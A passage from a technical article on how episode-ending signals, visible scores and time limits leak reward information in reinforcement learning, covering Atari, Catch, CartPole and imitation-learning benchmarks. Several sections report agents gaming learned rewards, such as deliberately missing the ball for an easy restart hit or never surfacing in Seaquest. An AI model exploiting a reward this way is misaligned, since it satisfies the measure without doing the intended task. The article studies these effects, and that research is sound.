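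The designer decided that failure should send the player back to the start, and a curious agent can learn to avoid failure because the start is familiar. The reset therefore still gives the agent some information about the task, which weakens any claim that its score doesn't depend at all on how episodes end. But masking the end-of-episode signal does remove the rule that the future after death is worth zero. The agent has to learn what a restart is worth, and in the repetitive loop above, it would prefer to restart.

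An experiment could separate the two routes by restarting each game at a random stage of play instead of at the opening screen. Death would then no longer lead reliably to the most familiar part of the game. If the agent stopped avoiding death, that would suggest the familiar opening had caused the avoidance. Burda and colleagues do not report running this experiment.

The screen can also reveal the score, even when the score isn't used as a reward and the end-of-episode flag is masked. OpenAI notes that a curious agent is rewarded for on-screen score changes that are hard to predict. In Bowling, the curious agent played better than agents trained directly on a clipped version of the score. The team attributes this to the scoreboard flashing unpredictably after a strike.

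### How research from 2025 and 2026 treats the ending

Recent work has no single convention. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses the common formula of adding β times the intrinsic reward to the task reward. If a learner estimates one value for that sum and receives the done flag, both rewards stop when the episode ends, which brings back the hidden survival bonus, scaled by β.

A bonus can still make an agent less cautious in this arrangement. *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) adds an RND bonus for unfamiliar combinations of foot position and terrain. Without it, the robot barely lifted its feet, apparently to avoid falling, even though another reward term encouraged it to lift them. The bonus targeted foot positions, and this evidently outweighed any extra incentive to be cautious.

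The RND baseline in *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for teams of agents, calculates separate advantages for the task and intrinsic rewards, then adds them. An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than expected. Calculating them separately makes it possible to end the task return at game over and continue the intrinsic return, as in the original RND agent.

*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses a learning target with no done term, so it never sets the value of the next state to zero. The target also adds an RND bonus to the task reward and subtracts the agent's average reward, which cancels any constant bonus.

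Another approach keeps the flag but limits how much intrinsic reward an episode can earn, however long it lasts. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gives an agent three artificial needs, each starting at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The intrinsic reward at each step is the fall in the sum of their squares. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel when these rewards are added up, leaving the starting sum of squares minus the final one. The starting sum is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so no episode can earn more than that. The cap also holds with discounting. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) derives a similar bound for four needs with adjustable weights.

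A cap on the reward doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the task. When Metoyer gave PPO agents an extra action that reset their needs, the agents solved a simple key-and-door puzzle in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without that action. They usually failed even though solving the puzzle earned more total reward than anything an unsuccessful agent could do.

A stricter approach subtracts the intrinsic reward at the end of the episode. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) examines one such method, potential-based intrinsic motivation. If an episode of N steps has earned a discounted intrinsic return of U, the final step carries a penalty of U/γ^(N−1). Discounted back to the start, the penalty is U, so it cancels the hidden survival bonus. The penalty becomes enormous in long games, reaching about 23,000 times U at γ = 0.99 and N = 1,001. In Montezuma's Revenge,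 an agent trained with this method and RND never scored a point.

Masking the flag can cause problems if the novelty bonus resets every episode. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) studies two such episodic bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching situations that are new within the current episode. One of them, E3B, compares each observation with a record of the episode so far and gives a smaller bonus for features that resemble earlier ones. The record is empty after a reset, so the agent gets the full bonus for the opening screen again, however often it saw that screen in earlier episodes. If the return continued across resets, an agent that had run out of new things to see could get more reward by dying and starting again.

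## Adding or hiding end signals when the agent sees the score

The end-of-episode signal affects what an agent learns even when the agent learns from the true score and has no hidden reward to uncover, because the signal determines where the learning target stops counting future points. Researchers have studied this effect by adding end signals in the middle of a game, masking the real ones, and correcting signals that only mark a time limit.

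### Ending the episode at each lost life

The 2015 deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a value for every available action and normally takes the highest-valued one. It played Atari games through a software platform called the Arcade Learning Environment. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the platform, ends an episode when the game ends. DQN's designers also ended an episode at every lost life during training, but they tested the agent on whole games.

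Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, rebuilt the system and found that this choice was essential for matching the published scores, although the original paper mentioned it only briefly. Their version, trained for 50 million steps, averaged 339 points in Breakout, compared with 401 for the original, and 6,309 in Seaquest, compared with 5,286.

They also compared agents trained with and without the life signal. In Breakout, the agent with the signal improved much faster. The agent without it reached similar scores about halfway through training, but with much higher variance. In Seaquest, the agent with the signal stayed well ahead throughout.

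The paper presents this comparison as learning curves and doesn't state how many training runs they represent. The number of runs matters because DQN's scores are unstable. Roderick and colleagues mention that an agent averaging over 400 points in Breakout may average only about 200 after further training. A lead that lasts throughout training, as in Seaquest, is less likely to be due to chance than a gap at any one point.

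The life signal makes the loss from a mistake appear larger, just as it does for an agent rewarded only for survival. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent scores an average of 0.05 points per step, so its expected discounted return at γ = 0.99 is 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5. Suppose also that a missed ball interrupts play for 20 steps and that game over is still far away. Without the life signal, the miss reduces the expected return to 0.99²⁰ × 5 ≈ 4.1, a loss of about 0.9. With the signal, the agent loses all 5 because the return after the miss is treated as zero.

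Both versions penalize a miss, so an agent without the life signal can still learn to avoid misses, but from weaker evidence. This fits with that agent catching up late in Breakout. Seaquest has longer episodes and many more moving objects, which probably makes the weaker evidence harder to use.

### Objections to the life signal

Roderick and colleagues found the method very useful but raise two objections to it. One is that the start of each life depends on how the agent played the last one. An agent that broke many bricks before missing the ball begins its next life with few bricks left. Standard theory assumes that episodes start from a fixed distribution of states, but here the agent's policy changes that distribution. The agent also gets no credit or blame for the position it leaves behind, because its learning target stops at the lost life.

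They also object that the signal gives the agent strong prior information, which may not be available in real-world robotics or more open-ended games. To get the signal, they had to modify the platform interface they used, which didn't report the number of lives.

Risking a life can be the better choice, though they found it hard to imagine a situation in which losing one would be the best policy. Suppose the agent in the example above can attempt a jump that succeeds 40% of the time and leads to a position worth 12. A failed jump loses a life and leaves a future worth 4.1. The attempt is worth 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 4.1 ≈ 7.3, more than the 5 for staying put. If a lost life ends the episode, the attempt appears to be worth only 4.8, so the agent stays where it is.

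In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) recommend using only the game-over signal. They acknowledge that agents trained this way often struggle to learn what a lost life means. But they consider the benefit of the life signal questionable, and they cite earlier work in which it made an agent perform worse. They also argue that agents should rely on as little game-specific information as possible.

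*Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework for this kind of research, follows that advice and turns the life signal off by default. Its experiments show that the signal helps in some of the simpler games. It says the signal does harm in other games because the agent cannot learn the true consequences of losing a life.

Practice still varied after this advice. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) repeats the recommendation and notes that some papers end training episodes at each lost life but test on whole games. *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021) describes another variant, which ends the training episode at the first lost life. It warns that an agent trained this way may learn only to avoid dying rather than to collect rewards. Atari scores from different papers may therefore come from agents that received different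 information in training, even if the tests were identical.

### Hiding the end of each ball in Catch

Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, made the opposite change by masking the real end signals. Luo mainly studied Disco103 (Disco), a learning rule found by an automated search, and compared it with the human-designed algorithms DQN, PPO and A2C.

One test used Catch, a game where a ball falls down a small grid and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. A catch earns +1 and a miss earns −1. Either way, the episode ends and a new ball appears. Luo scaled the scores so that random play is 0 and perfect play is 1. A second test used Breakout from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and measured points per step. Each result combines 18 training runs.

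| Algorithm | Catch, with signal | Catch, masked | MinAtar Breakout, with signal | Change when masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2C | 0.996 | 0.0007 | 0.0847 | −0.0072 |
| PPO | 0.985 | 0.738 | 0.0843 | −0.0030 |
| DQN | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.0859 | −0.0024 |
| Disco | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.0875 | −0.0042 |

The effect of masking end signals depended on both the algorithm and the game. In Catch, masking reduced A2C to random play but had almost no effect on Disco. In MinAtar Breakout, it cut A2C's reward rate by only 8% and Disco's by 5%.

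The effect of masking can't have come from losing information about the goal. A ball in Catch takes seven steps to fall whatever the player does, so an agent can't learn what the game rewards from the signal's timing. Luo's control runs support this. In one of them, masked agents received an artificial signal every seven steps, and their scores matched those of the unmasked agents to every reported digit, so the artificial signal evidently came at the same moments as the real one.

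### Why A2C collapsed

A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy together with a value function called the critic. It makes an action more likely if the result was better than the critic's estimate. Luo doesn't identify the cause of the collapse, but the paper's settings and control runs suggest one.

With the end signal, the last step of a perfect player's episode is worth 1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. Without it, that value also includes the rewards from all the balls still to come. At Luo's discount factor of 0.997, these are worth about 47 to a perfect player, so a catch is worth 48 and a miss 46. The difference is still 2, but an error of about 4% in the critic's estimate is now equally large.

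The critic's estimate also has to change much more during learning when the signal is masked. A random player misses seven balls out of eight, so its value is about −36 with the signal masked, and the estimate has to rise by 84 points to reach the value of perfect play. With the signal, it rises from about −0.75 to 1.

Two more control runs suggest that the problem came from the critic's estimates of reward beyond each batch. A2C recovered to 0.992 with an artificial end signal every 29 steps, but did no better than random play with one every 100 steps. A2C learned from batches of 29 steps, so the 29-step signal apparently fell at the end of every batch and prevented A2C from adding the critic's estimate there. With a signal every 100 steps, nearly every batch still ended with such an estimate.

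(Disco's results support this reading. Its scores with the 29-step signal are identical to its masked scores. Disco trains on 28 transitions from each set of 29 observations, so a signal that falls between batches would never reach it.)

Within a batch, rewards from later balls still affect the credit that A2C gives to actions on the current ball. This probably slowed learning. A2C needed about 103,000 steps to reach Luo's performance threshold with the 29-step signal, compared with 34,000 for the real signal. But it did learn, so mixing rewards from different balls can't explain the collapse on its own.

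Large values can stop this version of A2C from learning even when the end signal is present. When Luo multiplied all the rewards in Catch by 1,000, A2C scored 0.002. Adding PopArt, a method that rescales the critic's targets to a standard size, raised the score to 0.996. Luo doesn't report testing PopArt on masked Catch, which would be a natural next step.

The size of the values is probably not the whole explanation, because a perfect player's values reach only about 12 when there is a signal every 100 steps. The agent can't see when the next artificial signal is due, so the same position may be worth 1 or 12 depending on how many steps remain. A2C may also have needed more training than the 348,000 steps it received.

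### Why the other agents coped

Features of the other algorithms probably protect them from this problem. DQN compares the values of different actions in the same state, so a large value common to all of them mostly cancels out. PPO makes up to 16 updates from each batch, while A2C normally makes one, so PPO's critic has more chances to catch up. Even so, only 11 of the 18 masked PPO runs reached the threshold in Catch.

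Disco compresses large values before learning them and keeps running averages of the size of its errors. It scored at least 0.8 in Catch with rewards scaled from a thousandth to a thousand times their normal size. Masking slowed it a little, increasing the steps it needed to reach the threshold from about 22,000 to 28,000.

A2C was better placed to cope with masking in MinAtar Breakout than in Catch. Its Breakout games lasted nearly 70 steps, judging by the scores in Luo's other Breakout runs, so most 29-step batches ended mid-game. A2C therefore had to estimate future rewards beyond the batch even with the end signal present. Masking changed only about one learning target in 70, compared with one in seven in Catch.

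The critic's task was also easier than in Catch. Judging from Luo's comparisons with random play, a random player earns roughly 0.044 points per step in this game. Without the end signal, and with a discount factor of 0.997, that rate gives a discounted value of about 15, while the trained A2C agent's rate gives about 28. The critic's estimate therefore has to rise by 13 or 14 points, compared with 84 in Catch.

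The changes in MinAtar Breakout are larger than they look, because random play already earns about half as much per step as a trained agent. If random play counted as zero, as it does in Catch, the losses would be roughly 10% for Disco and 17% for A2C. Points per step can also hide shorter games. After a miss, the game restarts at once with a full wall, so an agent that fails more often can keep scoring at nearly the same rate.

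Luo also tested a version of Catch with no resets, in which the ball bounces and play continues. Disco scored 0.939 and DQN 0.769, but A2C scored only 0.006. A2C therefore also struggles with Catch when the game really has no end.

### Time limits mistaken for real endings

The end signals in Catch marked real endings, but a time limit usually doesn't mark one. Pardo and colleagues show how treating a time limit as a real ending affects the values an algorithm learns.

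The paper's simplest example is a grid with two goals in opposite corners, worth 50 and 20 points. Each move costs 1 point and staying still costs nothing. Each episode starts in a random cell and ends at a goal or after three steps. The agent can't see how much time remains.

A cell next to the 50-point goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49. From a cell further away, two thirds of the moves lead to another step, and the learner adds the discounted value of the next cell. The other third run into the time limit, and it adds nothing. With γ = 0.99, the learned value is therefore

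V(s) = ⅔(−1 + 0.99 V(s′)) + ⅓(−1) = −1 + 0.66 V(s′)

where s′ is the best neighbouring cell. The learner multiplies the future by 0.66 per move when the intended discount factor is 0.99.

With the correction, which bootstraps through the time limit, the value of a state n steps before the limit becomes

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)]

where E stands for the average over possible outcomes and sₙ is the state at the cut-off. In the grid, this changes the rule to V(s) = −1 + 0.99 V(s′).

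The table applies both rules to cells at different distances from the 50-point goal, ignoring the smaller goal. The last column shows the best possible result if the three-step limit were part of the task.

| Moves to the goal | Time limit treated as an ending | With the correction | Best result within three steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
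| 4 | 12.0 | 44.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 43.1 | 0 |

The uncorrected values are wrong for both versions of the task. The value four moves from the goal, 12.0, is far too low for an agent with unlimited time and too high for an agent with three steps, which can't reach the goal and would do best to stay still.

These errors change what the agent does. In a cell two moves from the 20-point goal and five from the 50-point goal, the uncorrected agent values the routes at 11.5 and 6.9, so it heads for the smaller goal. With the correction, the values are 17.8 and 43.1, so it heads for the larger one. In the experiment, the uncorrected agent likewise went for the nearest goal, even when it didn't have enough time to get there, and the corrected agent went for the most rewarding one.

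Pardo and colleagues also tested the correction in a task that has no real ending. A simulated ball pushes a cube to a target, earns 1 point, and gets a new target. They trained PPO agents in episodes of 50 steps and tested them for 1,000 steps. The best corrected agent reached 36 targets in one test episode, compared with 21 for the best uncorrected agent. The uncorrected agents also got much worse as training continued. The target counts are best results, not averages, but they agree with the results from Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot.

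When the time limit was part of the task and the Hopper agent could see how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the 300-step limit and gain extra distance, since falling then didn't reduce its reward. Without that information and without discounting, it learned to stand still and collect the survival bonus.

Many agents perform well even though their algorithms make this mistake. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons, including time limits so long that agents rarely reach them, as in Atari games with a five-minute limit, and discount factors low enough to reduce the error.

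### Where an action's consequences end

By Pardo and colleagues' rule, a lost life isn't a real ending either, because the player can still score with the next one. The correct target would include the value of the next life, but DQN's training target omitted it. This is formally the same mistake as treating a time limit as an ending, yet the agent learned faster in Breakout, because a lost life usually follows an error by the agent and the missing future value penalizes that error. A time limit instead penalizes whatever the agent happens to be doing when time runs out.

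The artificial signals in Catch also came at times unrelated to the agent's play, but the 29-step signal rescued A2C. In Catch, the agent's current actions don't affect its rewards from later balls, so a learner can ignore those balls and still choose its actions well. In the cube task, the positions of the ball and cube at step 50 determine how soon the agent can reach the next target, so a learner that ignores what follows loses useful information.

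The end-of-episode signal can therefore help the learner even when it reveals nothing about the reward. It marks the point after which the agent's earlier actions no longer matter, so the learner doesn't have to estimate a future it can't influence. In Catch, DQN and Disco learned without the signal, but A2C couldn't, at least with Luo's settings.

This makes masking experiments harder to interpret. If an agent's score falls when researchers hide the end signal, the signal may have revealed the goal, or the learning algorithm may have used it to limit its estimates. Curious agents trained without the signal could be affected too. Burda and colleagues trained theirs with PPO, which lost about a quarter of its score in masked Catch, although their settings and rewards differed from those in the Catch experiment.

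Artificial end signals at fixed intervals could help separate the two explanations. Their timing doesn't depend on success or failure, but they limit how far ahead the algorithm has to estimate. If they restored the score, a leak would be an unlikely cause of the original drop. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the interval might be unsuitable, as the 100-step signal was for A2C.

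## Learning from human preferences with episode ends hidden

When a designer can't write down a reward, people can judge the agent's behaviour instead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents this way on seven Atari games and eight simulated-robot tasks, without ever giving them the task reward. They wanted to know whether human judgements alone could teach the task, and a done flag would have given the agents a second source of information about it.

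### From comparisons to a reward

Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes its policy to raise the total reward predicted by a neural network, the reward model.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from the agent's play, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
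3. The reward model trains on the answers.

The reward model gives every step a number. If the numbers in clip A add up to R_A and those in clip B to R_B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

Training adjusts the model to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. A person should prefer a clip 73% of the time if its total predicted reward is 1 higher than the other clip's, and 88% of the time if it is 2 higher. Christiano and colleagues also assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers these figures to 71% and 84%.

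The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards, and the clips have the same length. Adding 0.5 to the reward at every step of two 25-step Atari clips raises both totals by 12.5 and leaves the prediction unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't determine whether the rewards should be positive or negative. Christiano and colleagues shift the rewards so that they average zero, but any other average would fit the comparisons equally well.

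### Why the flag would spoil the test

If the agent received the done flag, the arbitrary constant in the learned reward could push it towards surviving or towards ending the episode early. In Breakout, an agent could get a respectable score from a reward model that had learned nothing, if the model's output happened to be positive.

Christiano and colleagues found that ending conditions carried information about the task even when the agent couldn't observe the reward, so they removed all variable-length episodes. In Atari, they masked both lost lives and the ends of games, which made the learning algorithm treat everything as one continuous episode. Their list of standard Atari settings contradicts this by including an episode end at each lost life, but the explicit description of masking is probably the accurate one. In the robot tasks, a fall no longer ended the episode.

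Christiano and colleagues (2017) give no figures for how much the end-of-episode flag would have helped, but the survival-only scores that Brown and colleagues published in 2019 allow a rough estimate. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, repeated the preference experiment with a version of DQN, again with episode ends hidden. Their paper lists approximate scores for both experiments, apparently from runs in which a program replaced the human judge and picked the clip with more true reward.

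| Game | Survival-only reward, with PPO | Preferences, with A2C | Preferences, with DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 5,583.5 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 68.85 | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | −5.3 | 20 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 17,073.75 | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The A2C agents learned from 5,500 comparisons and the DQN agents from 6,800. The survival-only agent outscored the A2C agent in Breakout and Q*bert, and the DQN agent in Beam Rider and Q*bert. If episode ends had not been hidden, a good score in these games would have been weak evidence that the reward model had learned anything. Pong and Seaquest are safer tests because the survival-only agent failed in both. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different learning algorithms and the survival-only figures are the best of three runs.

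A2C did no better than random play in Luo's masked version of Catch, but it learned in most of these games, presumably because their episodes are much longer.

### Putting failure back as a penalty

Most of these games deduct no points when the player dies. A judge that only counted points could not distinguish a clip in which the agent dies without scoring from one in which nothing happens. Christiano and colleagues therefore had the simulated judge apply a penalty when a game ended, except in Pong. In the robot tasks, they replaced the old ending conditions with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, for example by falling over. In both cases, the agent had to learn about the penalty from the comparisons.

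The paper doesn't explain why Pong has no end-of-episode penalty, but the rules suggest a reason. A penalty at the end of a game would punish winning as well as losing, whereas in the other six games the end usually means the player has failed. Pong also deducts a point for each missed ball, so the agent already has a reason to avoid failure.

To decide where to apply a penalty, the researchers had to know whether an ending meant failure, which is the same information a done flag can leak. The penalty therefore puts some of that information back by hand. However, the penalty reaches the agent only through comparisons, so the reward model still has to learn what failure looks like, and the experiment still tests whether it can. The penalty is also limited in size, whereas a done flag removes all future reward.

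The human judges received similar information in their instructions. In the shooting games, they were told that getting shot was "very bad". A clip that showed the agent dying was "definitely bad", but one that began after the death counted as average play. The judges also had to ignore how many lives the agent had left. For Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, they had to put standing upright first. Human feedback clearly outperformed simulated feedback on that task, and Christiano and colleagues credit this instruction for the difference.

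Judges can reasonably supply this information, since deciding what counts as failure is part of describing a task. But they can penalize failure too heavily. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiment, the agent became passive after people judging Montezuma's Revenge marked down clips in which it died, even though the game's score doesn't penalize death.

### When dying costs too little

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games using recordings of an expert player as well as comparisons. They hid lost lives and game endings from the agents, and again applied a penalty at the end of each game, except in Pong. Each round of 100,000 steps was effectively one long episode.

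In Seaquest, the player's submarine has to surface before its air runs out. Ibarz and colleagues found that their agents never learned to surface in any version of the experiment, and they attribute this to the missing episode boundaries. They argue that an agent that stays underwater gains extra shooting time, which outweighs the small penalty at the end of the game.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose shooting earns 0.1 per step, so uninterrupted shooting has a discounted return of 10 at γ = 0.99. Suppose also that surfacing for air takes 40 steps and dying interrupts play for 10 steps.

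| Choice | Future value with a flag at each lost life | Future value with the flag masked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surface for air | 6.69 | 6.69 |
| Run out of air | 0 | 9.04, minus any penalty |

With the flag masked, the agent should surface only if the penalty is greater than 2.35. The penalty was applied at the end of the game, not with each lost submarine, so most deaths were penalized even less.

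The Seaquest agent scored about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the true score. Masking is only one cause of this gap. Comparisons show which clip is better but not by how much, so the reward model undervalued the large bonus for bringing divers to the surface. The clips the judge compared also covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

A similar problem arose in Pong and Breakout because the human judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes missed the ball on purpose because the restart offered an easy hit. Hiding the episode ends probably contributed, since with a done flag at each lost life in Breakout, the agent would not have been credited for the next hit when it chose to miss.

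In Pong, the agent also sometimes repeated the same volley indefinitely when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. It had learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. Since the agent received no done flag, the likely cause was an incomplete reward model, trained only on early play.

### The score on the screen

A reward model given the whole screen could learn to predict reward from the displayed score alone. Both teams therefore covered the score with a black rectangle. Christiano and colleagues also hid the count of remaining enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro, where points accumulate in proportion to speed.

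Michaud and colleagues later showed that this precaution was justified. They trained reward models to predict the true reward at each step with the score visible, then blurred one part of the screen at a time to find which parts affected the prediction. In Seaquest, the score display mattered most. The model could predict the reward just by detecting a change in the digits. When the researchers hid the score, the model's predictions became much noisier.

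The Breakout model's predictions depended mainly on the ball. Hiding the score didn't affect them, because Breakout updates its score display one step after the agent receives the reward, too late to help the model predict it. Seaquest updates its score display immediately.

Michaud and colleagues also trained PPO agents on the true reward and on the output of these models.

| Game and display | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward |
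| --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 |

These results are a poor measure of the leak. When the score was hidden, the learned-reward agent lost a larger share of its points in Breakout (37%), where the reward model didn't rely on the display, than in Seaquest (24%), where it did. The agents trained on the true reward also did worse, although their reward didn't depend on the screen. The blurring test and the noisy predictions are better evidence that the Seaquest model used the displayed score.

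Hiding the score can also cause problems. Ibarz and colleagues accidentally covered slightly different areas of the screen in the expert's recordings and the agent's own games. This mismatch reduced scores to zero in the games where the agent relied most on the recordings.

### CartPole and the one-bit argument

The developers of imitation, an open-source library for learning from human data, recommend testing reward-learning and imitation algorithms only in environments with fixed-length episodes. They argue that an algorithm can solve some popular tasks with variable-length episodes by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward.

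One of their examples is CartPole, a standard version of pole balancing. Gymnasium's *cart pole* page lists a limit of 500 steps per episode. The table shows the undiscounted return under four possible reward models for an agent that balances the pole throughout and one that drops it after 40 steps.

| Reward model | Balances for 500 steps | Drops it, episode ends | Drops it, episode continues to step 500 |
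| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 always | 500 | 40 | 500 |
| −1 always | −500 | −40 | −500 |
| +1 upright, 0 fallen | 500 | 40 | 40 |
| −1 upright, −2 fallen | −500 | −40 | −960 |

When the episode ends as soon as the pole falls, a constant reward of +1 produces the same returns as a reward model that distinguishes an upright pole from a fallen one. A reward-learning algorithm that outputs a positive number for every input would therefore appear to have solved CartPole.

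The model in the bottom row also gives an upright pole a higher reward than a fallen one, and its rewards differ from those of the model in the row above by a constant 2. The two models can't be distinguished by comparing clips of equal length. But if a fall ends the episode, an agent trained on the bottom row earns the most reward by dropping the pole immediately. With a fixed horizon, balancing earns the most under both models, while under either constant reward it earns no more than letting the pole fall.

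In MountainCar, the developers' other example, a car has to reach the top of a hill, and the episode ends when it gets there. Here negative rewards are the useful ones, because they favour ending the episode sooner. An algorithm biased towards positive rewards would do well in CartPole and badly in MountainCar without having learned anything about either task.

In 2022 the blogger amy12xx, in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, tested the argument on small mazes and simple 3D rooms. She removed the part of an imitation algorithm's training that used the expert's examples, leaving a network that gave every observation the same negative reward. Agents trained on this network quickly learned several of the tasks, while the intact algorithm failed. She suggests that training to match the expert interfered with the leaked signal.

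The trick didn't work in a maze with lava, where both reaching the goal and touching the lava ended the episode, so no single sign could make the agent seek one ending and avoid the other. The agents also didn't learn when she replaced the network with constants she chose herself, although in theory a suitable negative constant should have worked. She mentions tuning and the discount factor as possible reasons. The experiment supports the one-bit argument but doesn't show that a constant alone produced the successes.

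### How the rule works in software

By default, the imitation library raises an error if a user tries to train its preference-learning algorithm or either of its two adversarial imitation algorithms on episodes of varying length. (Adversarial imitation trains a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's and uses the network's output as a reward.) The check doesn't apply to behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action in each situation, or to DAgger, an interactive version of it. Both learn from individual steps, so they can't exploit episode length.

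Users can switch off the check, and the developers list three cases where this may be appropriate:

- The user is studying the bias itself, for example by comparing fixed and variable horizons.
- The user only wants to test that the software runs.
- The ending condition is trivial compared with the task. A robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube gets little help from learning that it shouldn't fall over, but the developers still want researchers to disclose the leak prominently.

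A companion project, seals, supplies environments that meet the rule. They are versions of common benchmarks without side channels such as episode boundaries or a visible score (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020, *seals User Guide*). For tasks that normally end early, seals provides two software wrappers that hide the done flag in different ways.

One method hides the end of an episode by restarting the environment immediately, much as in Christiano and colleagues' Atari games. By default, it also discards the final observation, so the reward model's input may never include the moment of failure. The other method holds the agent in an absorbing state, where the screen stays the same and actions have no effect. Failure then lasts for the rest of the episode, so the agent can't use it to get a fresh start the way the Breakout agent did by dropping the ball.

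A separate wrapper blacks out chosen parts of the screen. Version 0.2 added this masking to seven Atari environments to hide the score, according to HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases* page.

Some algorithms succeed without help from early endings. In *IMITATION*, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) tested their library's imitation algorithms on five simulated robots whose episodes never ended early. On Hopper, the adversarial method GAIL scored 2,671, compared with 2,631 for the expert and −60 for random actions. A related method, AIRL, also matched the expert on Hopper but scored −110 on Ant, where the expert scored 2,408 and random actions scored −356. Their table doesn't include the library's preference-learning algorithm.

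### Two tasks that expose the bias

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of tiny tasks built to detect algorithms that favour long or short episodes. The agent can move back and forth between two states until the episode ends after ten steps, or leave early through a third state. Every state is worth +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave as soon as possible. The researchers ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds.

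| Algorithm | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAIL, two implementations | As good as the expert | Worse than random |
| GAIL, a third implementation | Worse than random | As good as the expert |
| Preference learning | From random to expert, depending on the run | From random to expert, depending on the run |

The three versions of GAIL are nominally the same algorithm but have opposite biases. A researcher who tested them only on EarlyTerm+ would wrongly conclude that two of them worked and the third was broken.

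The preference learner's results vary because its comparisons contain no information. It compares clips of equal length, and every state in a task has the same reward, so every comparison is a tie. The reward model therefore keeps its random initial values. If they happen to favour the right behaviour, the agent performs like an expert. Freire and colleagues attribute the problem to the implementation, which ignores the fact that some clips lead to the episode ending early.

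The same thing would happen in ordinary CartPole if the judge compared clips by the official reward. Every step before the fall earns +1, so all clips of equal length would tie. A fixed horizon solves this only if the reward also differs between a fallen pole and an upright one.

### What a fixed horizon costs

The developers of the imitation library acknowledge that early endings tend to speed up reinforcement learning, because the agent spends less time in situations its actions can no longer change. For example, if an agent early in training drops the pole after 20 steps of a 500-step fixed-horizon CartPole episode, the remaining 480 steps, or 96% of its experience, come after the fall.

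Hiding episode ends also takes up more of human judges' time. Christiano and colleagues warned judges to expect many ties in the pendulum task because the pendulum had already fallen, and many "can't tell" answers because it had moved off the screen. Judges would see fewer of these clips if a fall ended the episode.

Tasks that end in success have a different problem, because the agent must keep acting after it reaches the goal until time runs out. amy12xx notes that the right action is then unclear. An absorbing state avoids this by making the remaining actions irrelevant, but the reward model still has to assign that state the right reward. If that reward is too low, the agent may stay near the goal without reaching it.

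These costs may help explain why practice varies. As of June 2026, the library's documentation still described fixed horizons as common in reward-learning papers but "unfortunately not ubiquitous". It gives no count, so it doesn't establish how many preference-learning papers from 2025 and 2026 follow the rule. Readers can check an individual paper by looking at its environment settings. Hopper, Walker and Ant normally end the episode when the robot falls, so in a paper that uses their default settings, episode ends still reveal information about the task reward.

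## Imitation learners that reward survival by accident

In the DERAIL tests, some implementations of the imitation algorithm GAIL were biased toward long episodes and others toward short ones. GAIL trains a classifier to recognize an expert's behaviour and converts the classifier's output into a reward. Programmers use several formulas for this conversion, and the choice of formula can make an agent prolong or shorten its episodes before it has learned anything from the expert.

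### From a classifier to a reward

An imitation learner receives recordings of an expert but no reward. With behavioural cloning, small errors carry the copy into situations missing from the recordings, where it makes larger errors. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced GAIL, which lets the agent practise in the environment. Training alternates between two steps:

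1. The agent acts, and a classifier D learns to distinguish its steps from the expert's. D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a step with state s and action a came from the expert.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the agent's policy so that its steps look more like the expert's, using a reward computed from D.

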